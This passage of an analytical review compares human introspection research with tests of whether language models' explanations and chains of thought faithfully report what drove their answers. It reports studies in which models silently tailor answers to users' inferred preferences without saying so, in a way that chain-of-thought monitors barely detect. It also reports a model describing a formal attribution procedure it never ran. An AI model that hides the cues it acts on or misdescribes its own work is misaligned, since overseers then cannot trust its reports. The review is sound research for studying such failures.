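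In 1971, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the studies that had made such comparisons. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that the judges had poor insight into their own judgements, because every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights.

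Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all of these studies had found some correspondence. They attributed this correspondence to training. Clinicians learn that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so they could probably have stated their weights before seeing any patients. Nisbett and Wilson therefore wanted researchers to add a control, such as asking each judge for the weights a colleague would use.

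Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a much stronger test. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it afterwards. Older studies had assumed that everyone adds up weighted cues. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, and found that only 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum.

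On average, a person's stated weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 in a study of choices between films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, and a single attribute is easy to report. Without any single-attribute users, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Morris and colleagues also compared these people with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and could earn a bonus by reporting that participant's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the participants. The observers shared the participants' general theories and saw the same choices, so neither can explain the difference. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation, though they can't rule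 out that participants drew on private theories about themselves or memories of similar choices. They also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44, which was too low.

Farber (2026), in a thesis on food choice, reports that people did much worse. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave their top ranking to the attribute that had apparently mattered most in their choices. Picking one of the nine attributes at random would have been right 11% of the time. But each participant made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had concluded from simulations that they needed about 100 to measure an individual's weights accurately. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have identified their top attribute correctly when the fitted ranking was wrong.

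### Features that people call necessary

People can know which cues mattered most to them and still misdescribe how they combined those cues. In studies by Morris and colleagues, only 35% to 47% of participants correctly identified which shortcuts they had and had not used, though guessing would have produced about 17%.

*Contingent necessity versus logical necessity in categorisation* (Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala, 2010) cites a finding by Larochelle, Cousineau and Archambault that people did not treat the features they had called necessary as necessary when they decided what belonged to a category. For instance, someone might say that a dog must have four legs, then call a three-legged animal a dog.

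The psychologist James Hampton suggested that a feature with a very large weight may seem strictly required, because hardly anything that lacks it is similar enough to the other members of the category. Pothos and colleagues add that whether a feature seems required depends on how many other features there are. They taught 100 students an invented category of figures called "Chomps", which had either four or eight parts. The students then judged six new figures, each with one part changed. Students who had learned the four-part figures accepted 1.64 of the six on average, and those who had learned the eight-part figures accepted 3.10. The changed parts were the same in both groups, so none of them was strictly necessary or unnecessary in itself.

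A person who says that a wolf *must* have a long muzzle may be describing a strong cue as if it were a requirement. An investigator can test this by showing that person a short-muzzled animal that otherwise looks like a wolf and asking whether it is a wolf.

### Were the tests of awareness fair?

In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that many experiments on self-report never gave people a fair chance to show what they knew. They set four criteria for a test of awareness. It should be reliable, so that factors such as a wish to please the experimenter don't affect the answers, and relevant, covering only information that bears on the decision. It should also be immediate, so that people have no time to forget, and sensitive, which requires giving people the same cues when they report as when they decided.

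Newell and Shanks think the stocking experiment fails on relevance. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and switched whenever the new pair was no worse, they would always end up choosing the right-most pair, because the stockings were identical. They would then have been telling the truth when they said they chose by quality, and position would have mattered only because it determined the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare them to a woman who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

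This objection is strong if the aim is to find out what the shoppers were thinking, but weaker if it is to find out what their choices depended on. Moving a pair of stockings from the left end to the right would have made people more likely to choose it, so their choices depended causally on position, whatever mental process was involved. A shop could not have used the shoppers' honest answers to find out why one pair was selling. The sequential rule is also a conjecture, since nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used it.

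Newell and Shanks also object that later studies found people better than observers at explaining their own behaviour, which fits the results of Morris and colleagues. Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that this understates the evidence. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but warn against inferring that there are no unconscious influences.

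K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, two psychologists who defended verbal reports as data, argued that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked to report. In their view, people can usually report what they are attending to while they work on a task, for instance by thinking aloud, and what they remember attending to shortly afterwards. Someone asked to explain *why* she did something may never have attended to the cause, and will then have to infer one. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were about causes, so their results are compatible with this view and cast much less doubt on a report such as "I looked at the price first" than on an explanation of why someone made a choice.

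### Asking about incidents instead of reasons

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method, which relies on accounts of particular events. In the 1980s, Klein studied fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire. They mostly described recognising a familiar kind of situation and acting on the first workable plan that came to mind, rather than comparing options as he had expected. Asking them why they chose one option over another would have made little sense, because they usually had not made such a choice.

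In this method, the interviewer asks for one difficult incident in which the expert's experience made a difference. The expert first tells the story from beginning to end. They then put the events on a timeline together and mark the moments when the expert's view of the situation changed or when a different action was possible. The interviewer returns to each moment and asks what the expert saw, heard and expected, and what a novice might have missed.

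Klein's best-known case is a lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning house moments before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement beneath him. He credited a sixth sense and mentioned none of the cues that he described when he went through the incident in detail. The living room had been hotter than a small kitchen fire could explain, the fire had been strangely quiet, and it had not responded to water as he expected.

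Some of these cues may have had no effect on him. Nobody can rerun the fire with a cooler living room to check, and Nisbett and Wilson warn that the longer people wait before reporting, the more likely they are to forget real influences and supply stereotyped ones. The method is good at producing candidate cues that an outsider would never have listed, but testing them requires cases where someone can vary them, as in policy capturing.

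### When people's reports are accurate

The two sides disagree more about why reports are accurate than about when. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately when the cues that influenced them come to mind easily and are plausible causes of the judgement, and when few other plausible causes are available. Morris and colleagues gave their participants nearly ideal conditions by this standard. Every attribute was named in a table, each was a sensible reason to prefer a home or a film, and participants reported on the attributes soon after choosing.

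Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook the influence of the order or position of the options, contrasts with the previous case, the surroundings, another person's tone of voice or posture, and things that did *not* happen, such as a greeting that never came. Morris and colleagues randomised the order of the options and attributes but did not ask whether the order had influenced anyone, so their results don't show that people can report such effects. They suggest an experiment that could test this, in which researchers would use subtle visual cues to change how people choose and then ask them how their choices had changed. Accurate answers would be much harder to explain by a shared theory.

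People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Morris and colleagues asked for a rating of each attribute, whereas the interviewers asked the shoppers an open question and then asked about position. A list makes people less likely to forget a cue, but it doesn't help if the decisive cue is missing. Asking about the right cue doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since virtually all the shoppers denied that position had mattered. A direct question may also prompt people to report influences that weren't there, as when the readers of the Updike extract credited the messy crib.

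### Annotators' reasons as evidence

Annotators label the examples a classifier learns from. Some projects also ask them for a rationale, such as a sentence of explanation or a mark on the words that justified the label. The evidence on self-report suggests treating a rationale as a claim about the annotator's judgement that still needs testing.

Annotators who work from written guidelines are in much the same position as the clinicians in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review. When they cite a cue from the guidelines, they may well be right, but much of that information was already in the guidelines. Their rationales are more informative when they include something unexpected. Annotators are least likely to mention an item's length, its layout or its contrast with the previous item, even if these affected the label. An annotator who had come to rely on snow when labelling wolves might still cite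 the muzzle, because muzzles are supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs.

It is risky to trust a rationale more because several annotators agree on it. Annotators who share a theory will agree with one another whether or not the theory describes how they label. In the job-applicant experiment, readers and observers agreed very closely about what affects liking (0.89), but the readers' reports correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects.

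A project can test its annotators as it would any other judge, by giving each of them enough items in which the suspected cues vary independently, fitting weights for those cues to the labels, and comparing the weights with the annotator's rationales. The cues should include some that nobody would think to cite, such as the order of the items. The project can also ask people who have not seen the items to guess what influenced the labels. If an annotator's rationales are no more accurate than these guesses, they give no evidence of special insight into the annotator's own judgements. Where this testing takes too much time or money, annotators can at least give their reasons immediately, with the item still in front of them, and say what they noticed before they say why it mattered.

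Rationales still record what people think *should* decide a label, which can help developers write guidelines or look for shortcuts. But if a model's explanation matches the annotators' rationales, that shows only that the explanation is plausible. Both the model and the annotators may have used other cues.

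## Testing a language model's account of its own decisions

Researchers can test a language model's explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson tested the shoppers' explanations, by changing a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Models are easier to test than people in one respect. A shopper's first choice between stockings could affect a second, but a researcher can ask a model the same question with and without a cue in separate conversations, and neither affects the other.

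A language model's explanation of its decision may be a justification the user asks for or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers test these explanations in three main ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it, compare the concepts the explanation names with the measured effects of those concepts, or check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Explanations have mostly done badly on hint tests and fairly well on prediction tests.

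### Planting a hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, and ask again with a hint in its favour, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
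4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose a model first answers that Saturn has the most moons, but switches to Jupiter when given a hint that a professor favours Jupiter. Its chain of thought explains that Jupiter has captured the most moons because it is the largest planet, and never mentions the professor. The test counts this explanation as unfaithful, because the hint seems to have changed the answer.

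*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the score as a fraction:

score = switches to the hinted answer whose explanation credits the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Questions on which the model keeps its original answer drop out of both counts.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) used planted cues of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that these models rarely mention the hints that influence them.

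Zaman and Srivastava got similar results from three small and medium-sized models. Their hints were the professor's opinion, a metadata tag, and black squares next to the favoured option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the explanations failed, and nearly all failed with the tag or the squares. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' judgements only 80% of the time.

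Newer models leave cues out too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, using cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, the question concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool return, which is the text a program sends back when the model calls it, for example to fetch emails. The cue either states the preference or leaves the model to infer it from evidence such as browsing history.

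Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than earlier studies. A chain of thought had to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference, and mentioning the preference was not enough. For all 15 models, chains of thought met this standard less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Moving the cue from a user message to a tool return lowered the rate by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

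A model that rarely follows a cue has little to hide, so the researchers also calculated how often models adopted the preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, the other 40% are silent adoption, which is 20% of all answers. On every model, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool returns than for user messages.

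The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates. A second judge model reproduced the main pattern but found more stated decisions for every model tested. Each preference also has only two sides, so an answer can match the cue by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not committed itself when the cue was absent. They tested no closed models, so the results may not apply to the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

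They also checked how much an overseer gains from reading the chain of thought. A monitor model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored how far the answer in each transcript had been tailored. With the chain of thought, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Without it, the monitor did at most 2 percentage points worse. Telling the tested models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between user messages and tool returns on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted cues in user messages more often.

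However, models do sometimes mention the hints they use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models hints that they had to decode, for instance by doing arithmetic, and the models tended to write out this reasoning even when they didn't need to.

### Comparing the concepts a model names with their effects

A hint test covers one cue that the experimenters added, but a model's ordinary verdicts depend on features already in the question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) test explanations of these ordinary verdicts. They use a language model to identify the concepts in a question, change one concept at a time, and measure how much each change affects the answer. They can then compare these effects with the model's explanations.

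Suppose a language model reads written descriptions of the 100 photographs of wolves and huskies, and gives exactly the same verdicts as the snow-using classifier. It also explains each verdict. Changing each feature in turn, and counting how often the explanations cite it, might give these figures:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed by changing it | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 44 | 5 |
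| Collar | 25 | 60 |
| Muzzle | 20 | 90 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.99. The model cites the muzzle most often, although the muzzle has the smallest effect, and hardly ever cites the snow. A hint test could not have found this, because nobody planted the snow in the descriptions.

This test works poorly when features act in combination. For the 46 photographs with snow, a long muzzle and no collar, all three measured effects are zero, so the test can't distinguish a good explanation of one of those verdicts from a bad one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for this reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They add that automatic edits can produce cases that make no sense: when they applied the method to records of breast cancer patients, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

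Mayne and colleagues also report that Matton and colleagues found that models explained themselves less faithfully on ethical questions and that larger models did worse than smaller ones. Mayne and colleagues' own results agree with the first finding but not clearly with the second.

### Asking the model or experimenting on it

A model can also score how much each feature influenced its decision, which makes its claims easier to compare with measurements. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B do this on ten datasets. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether "Nikon D850" and "Nikon D750" are the same camera. Along with each verdict, the model gave every feature an attribution score and proposed a counterfactual, a minimally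 edited input that it expected to reverse the verdict. The features were either whole fields, such as the product's model name, or single words.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the top 10% of features, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted the model's performance. If the scores are faithful, performance should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. To test the counterfactuals, they made each proposed edit and checked whether the model's verdict changed. They ran the same checks on three post-hoc methods, which explain a verdict by repeatedly changing the input and observing the output, as LIME does.

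| Check (whole fields) | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the removal curve (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Edits that reversed the verdict | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The comparison is somewhat unequal. CERTA, the method that scored 100%, builds each counterfactual by copying values from another record until the verdict changes, so each edit is already known to work. A model that explains itself has to predict an edit's effect without trying it. The models' own failure rate is therefore more informative. Roughly a fifth to a third of the edits they proposed did not have the intended effect.

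The self-explanations were also unstable. Teofili and colleagues tried three versions of the request, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that gave ten solved examples. The correlation between the resulting rankings of features averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and was often between 0 and 0.5 for the other two models. Some of this instability may reflect real differences in how the models decided, because a model that reasons step by step may decide differently from one that answers at once. It is harder to explain why, when the features were single words, hardly any of the words that a model changed in its counterfactual were among those it had scored highest in the same response.

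The researchers then asked each model how it had calculated its scores, and collected 20 answers from each. Claude consistently described a rough rule for comparing fields, and added that it had not run a full algorithm. ChatGPT-5 usually described a formal run of LIME, with formulas, but in some answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's account changed from one record to the next. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models had carried out a formal procedure.

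Post-hoc methods need many queries for each explanation, which is expensive with a large model. Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, ELLMER, which uses self-explanations to decide what to test:

1. Ask for attribution scores with each of the three prompts, and list the top features from each.
2. Keep the features that appear most often across the lists. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, add more.
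3. Run a post-hoc method that changes only those features.

The hybrid came close to the full methods in quality. With CERTA, the removal score differed by only 0.01 on average. The researchers report a saving of up to tenfold in their summary, but of tenfold to a hundredfold in their results.

This makes sense when models name roughly the right features but score them inaccurately. It is riskier when someone is looking for a cue that the model does not name. If "snow" is never listed, the hybrid never changes the snow, and its measurements of the muzzle and collar will not reveal that a feature is missing.

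### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from a different idea. If an explanation is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a related question that differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the related question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
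4. The first model answers the related question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time there, while Claude's cited low salary, an entry-level position, age and education. In the related question, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they read the other model's.

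The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and almost all of the related questions came from real records, which avoids the incoherent patients that automatic editing can create. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

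gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The improvement is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, a gain of about 35%. Explanations improved predictions overall for all 18 models, with gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

The gain varied widely by subject. Averaged over all models, it was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30%, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations.

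Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Nisbett and Wilson had raised the same doubt about people when they compared readers' reports with observers' guesses.

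| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other model families produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so another capable model could have written most of what helped the predictors without knowing how the first model reached its answer.

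The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, because they made fewer mistakes without explanations. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted a change when the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved this error for most of them.

Some explanations were badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues counted the cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. These made up about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and roughly 6% to 9% for the larger and newer models they list. These figures may overstate the harm the explanations did, since some of those predictions would have been wrong anyway.

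In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

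In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the related question changed the person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think this is because it is hard to describe how the most relevant features combine, rather than because the models were trying to hide bias. They note that their models had no clear incentive to misreport, so a model with such an incentive might behave differently.

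### Why the results look opposed

A model could do well on the prediction test and badly on the hint test. Its explanations might accurately describe how it weighs salary against length of service, yet never mention a hint such as a professor's opinion. The hint test covers only outside cues, and only cases in which the cue seems to have changed the answer, while the prediction test covers ordinary features, and any useful information about them counts. The two tests can also examine different texts. Hint tests usually examine chains of thought, which in the Qwen 3 family were less useful to predictors than explanations written for the user, despite being more than five times as long.

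Zaman and Srivastava also distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. In the wolf example, the model might explain its verdict on a photograph with snow, a long muzzle and no collar by citing only the muzzle and the missing collar. This explanation omits the snow, but it is true because those two features are enough for "wolf". If the animal is wearing a collar and the model cites the long muzzle, the explanation is false because only the snow produced the verdict. If snow were the planted hint, a test that looked only for the word "snow" would treat the two explanations alike.

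To find out how much apparent unfaithfulness is only omission, Zaman and Srivastava sampled up to 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. With the tags and black squares, extra samples made little difference. They conclude that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor is often incomplete rather than unfaithful.

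The 90% figure is possible even if most explanations omit the hint. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90% of the time, but a user who read only one would miss it 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that the model can mention the professor, but a user needs to know whether the explanation they read is likely to do so.

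They ran two other tests on the explanations that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, and the other trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. In many settings, more than 20% of these explanations passed the first test because the answer changed, and for some models more than half passed the second. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, though these results don't show that a reader could learn about the hint from it.

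Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, though they would keep using it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava object to basing such a conclusion mainly on hint tests. The two groups disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest, because Zaman and Srivastava also want several kinds of test and don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

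The prediction test also has a blind spot, because it uses real data. For example, an observer might read one of two explanations of why a photograph with snow, a long muzzle and no collar got the verdict "wolf", and treat that explanation as the whole rule. The observer then predicts the verdicts on inputs that differ from this photograph in one or two of those features. Six combinations of features do, and 39 of the 100 photographs have one of them.

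| Explanation | Correct, counting each combination once | Correct, counting each photograph once |
|---|---|---|
| "There is snow" | 5 of 6 | 29 of 39 |
| "Long muzzle and no collar" | 3 of 6 | 35 of 39 |

Both explanations are true but incomplete. The one that mentions snow is better if every combination counts equally, but the one that omits it is better on the actual photographs, because few of them show snow without also showing a long muzzle and no collar. An explanation that leaves out a shortcut can therefore score better on real data, for the same reason that an ordinary test set fails to reveal the shortcut.

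Explanations that help on average can also fail badly in individual cases. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by almost 10 points, yet all five predictors were wrong after reading 7.7% of them. Such explanations are useful to an auditor studying a model's general behaviour, but someone contesting a single verdict can't know whether its explanation is among the 7.7%.

Mayne and colleagues give another reason to move away from planted hints. Better models are less easily swayed by them, so fewer answers switch and the test has fewer cases to score. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that this problem depends on the cue. A model may learn to ignore a professor's wrong answer long before it stops adapting to what users seem to want. In their test, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's preference, which left plenty of cases to examine, though some of those matches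 would have happened by chance.

### When answers vary from run to run

In the July 2026 opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing tests based on changing the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. Their first objection is that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a changed answer may not result from the researchers' change.

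Random variation in a model's answers can look like the effect of a hint. Suppose a model answers a two-option question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, with or without a hint in favour of B. If researchers run each version once, the model will answer A without the hint and B with it in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4). The hint test will count all of these as answers that the hint changed, so an explanation that doesn't mention the hint will fail, even though it was right to leave it out.

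Repeated sampling solves this problem. If the researchers ask each version 100 times, they will find that B's share stays at about 40% and can conclude that the hint had no effect. Mayne and colleagues used repeated runs to calculate the gain for a perfect predictor, which would always guess the model's most common answer. The gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both. Variation between runs therefore explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100% and about a seventh of Gemma's.

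Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves ask researchers to account for variation instead of treating a single run as definitive, so this reply largely accepts their point. Their objection applies to tests that use one run, but not to changing inputs in general. They also don't discuss prediction tests.

Their second objection is that language models are sensitive to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. Sampling the same prompt again doesn't help. Researchers would need to reword the input in ways that shouldn't matter, and check that removing a feature changes the answer more than rewording does. In a related test, Mayne and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B three versions of the instructions on three datasets. The gain stayed between 26% and 30%, which suggests that their average doesn't depend much on wording, though individual answers still might.

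Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer to judge explanations partly by whether they help people make decisions. Faithfulness still needs to be measured, because in their view nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

Their last objection is that many tests treat each part of the input as contributing independently. A model may still label a review positive after researchers have removed every positive word, perhaps because it falls back on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation if the explanation cited the removed words. That inference is unjustified when several features are each enough for the verdict. An explanation that cites the snow for one of the 46 "wolf" verdicts is true, even though removing the snow doesn't change the verdict. To check the explanation, a researcher should instead keep the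 snow, shorten the muzzle and add a collar, and see whether the verdict is still "wolf".

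## Whether models have access to their own cues, and whether training improves their reports

Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people also applies to language models. An accurate explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if an outsider could not have guessed it equally well. A model has privileged access to its own decision process if it can predict or describe that process better than an outsider who has the same evidence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, also limit the outsider's computation. In their definition, a model introspects only if its way of getting information about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without such a limit, an outsider could run the model thousands of times on altered inputs and would nearly always predict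 or describe the process better than the model.

Privileged access would be most useful for cues that nobody suspects. An outsider can guess that a wolf classifier looks at muzzles, but might never think of snow.

### From access to trustworthy reports

The hope of learning a model's cues by asking it depends on an argument like this:

1. When a feature decides a verdict, the model contains the information that this feature decided it.
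2. That information reaches the process that writes the report.
3. The report expresses that information, and learned talk about reasons doesn't override it.
4. Therefore the report names the decisive feature.

A model that relies on snow must register the snow somewhere in its internal numbers, but this doesn't show that it contains information about whether the snow was decisive. A classifier can compute "snow, or a long muzzle and no collar" without ever computing what its verdict would have been on the same photograph without snow. If someone asked whether the snow was decisive, it would have to work that out then.

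Even if the information is there, ordinary training may not teach a model to use it in explanations. Models learn to talk about reasons partly from text in which people give theirs. A commenter on the post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* calls this training in acting rather than introspection, but allows that this might not hold if a model's processing were already close enough to human thought.

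### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test of privileged access. They fine-tuned a model (gave it extra training on examples) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, so they concluded that it had information about itself that its behaviour didn't reveal.

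This is evidence about models' answers and doesn't show whether they have access to the reasons for them. A model asked whether it would label a certain photograph "wolf" could silently work out its answer and report it without any information about which feature produced it.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, note that the models in that test needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. They instead asked models, without fine-tuning them, for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A language model also assigns a probability to every sentence, so they could compare its judgements with its own probabilities. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.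 The models certainly contained the relevant information, but apparently their reports didn't reflect it.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues had models write a sentence and then judge the temperature at which they had written it. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Other models judged the same temperature from the prompt and the sentence alone. The researchers conclude that models can seem to introspect under a looser definition while failing their stricter one. However, the software normally applies temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network may never receive that information. A model's failure to report its temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether it can report cues that the network does process.

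### Models with known preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about reasons more directly. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that the researchers had generated at random, and then asked the models to describe those preferences. The experiment is a form of policy capturing with a known answer:

1. Invent 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators.
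2. For each one, draw five weights at random between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher score, where score = w₁ × attribute₁ + … + w₅ × attribute₅.
3. Fine-tune the model on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights themselves never appear.
4. Have the model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and estimate from these the weights it has learned to use.
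5. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, without letting it state a choice.

The fine-tuning worked, in that the weights the models used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how well the models' reported weights correlated with the weights they used.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
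| Random preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reports by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never seen the choices, did hardly better than chance. General knowledge about condos therefore can't explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred their weights from their own earlier choices, because they never made a choice and reported a weight in the same conversation.

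Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They showed each model the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

The training also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't planted. They introduced 100 new decision-makers, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals, and had each model choose as those characters would. The accuracy of the models' reports about these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is the study's most encouraging result, but also the one that general knowledge could most easily explain. A model probably has a sensible idea of what Jean Valjean would want from a cereal, so another model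 might guess the weights too. The study compares each model only with itself before the training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement another model could have matched.

The experiment with random preferences has a similar problem. Anyone who had seen the 50 training choices for Macbeth could have estimated his weights by regression, as the researchers did with the models' choices. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned models could put into words something they had learned only from examples, but not that they did this better than an outsider with the same examples could.

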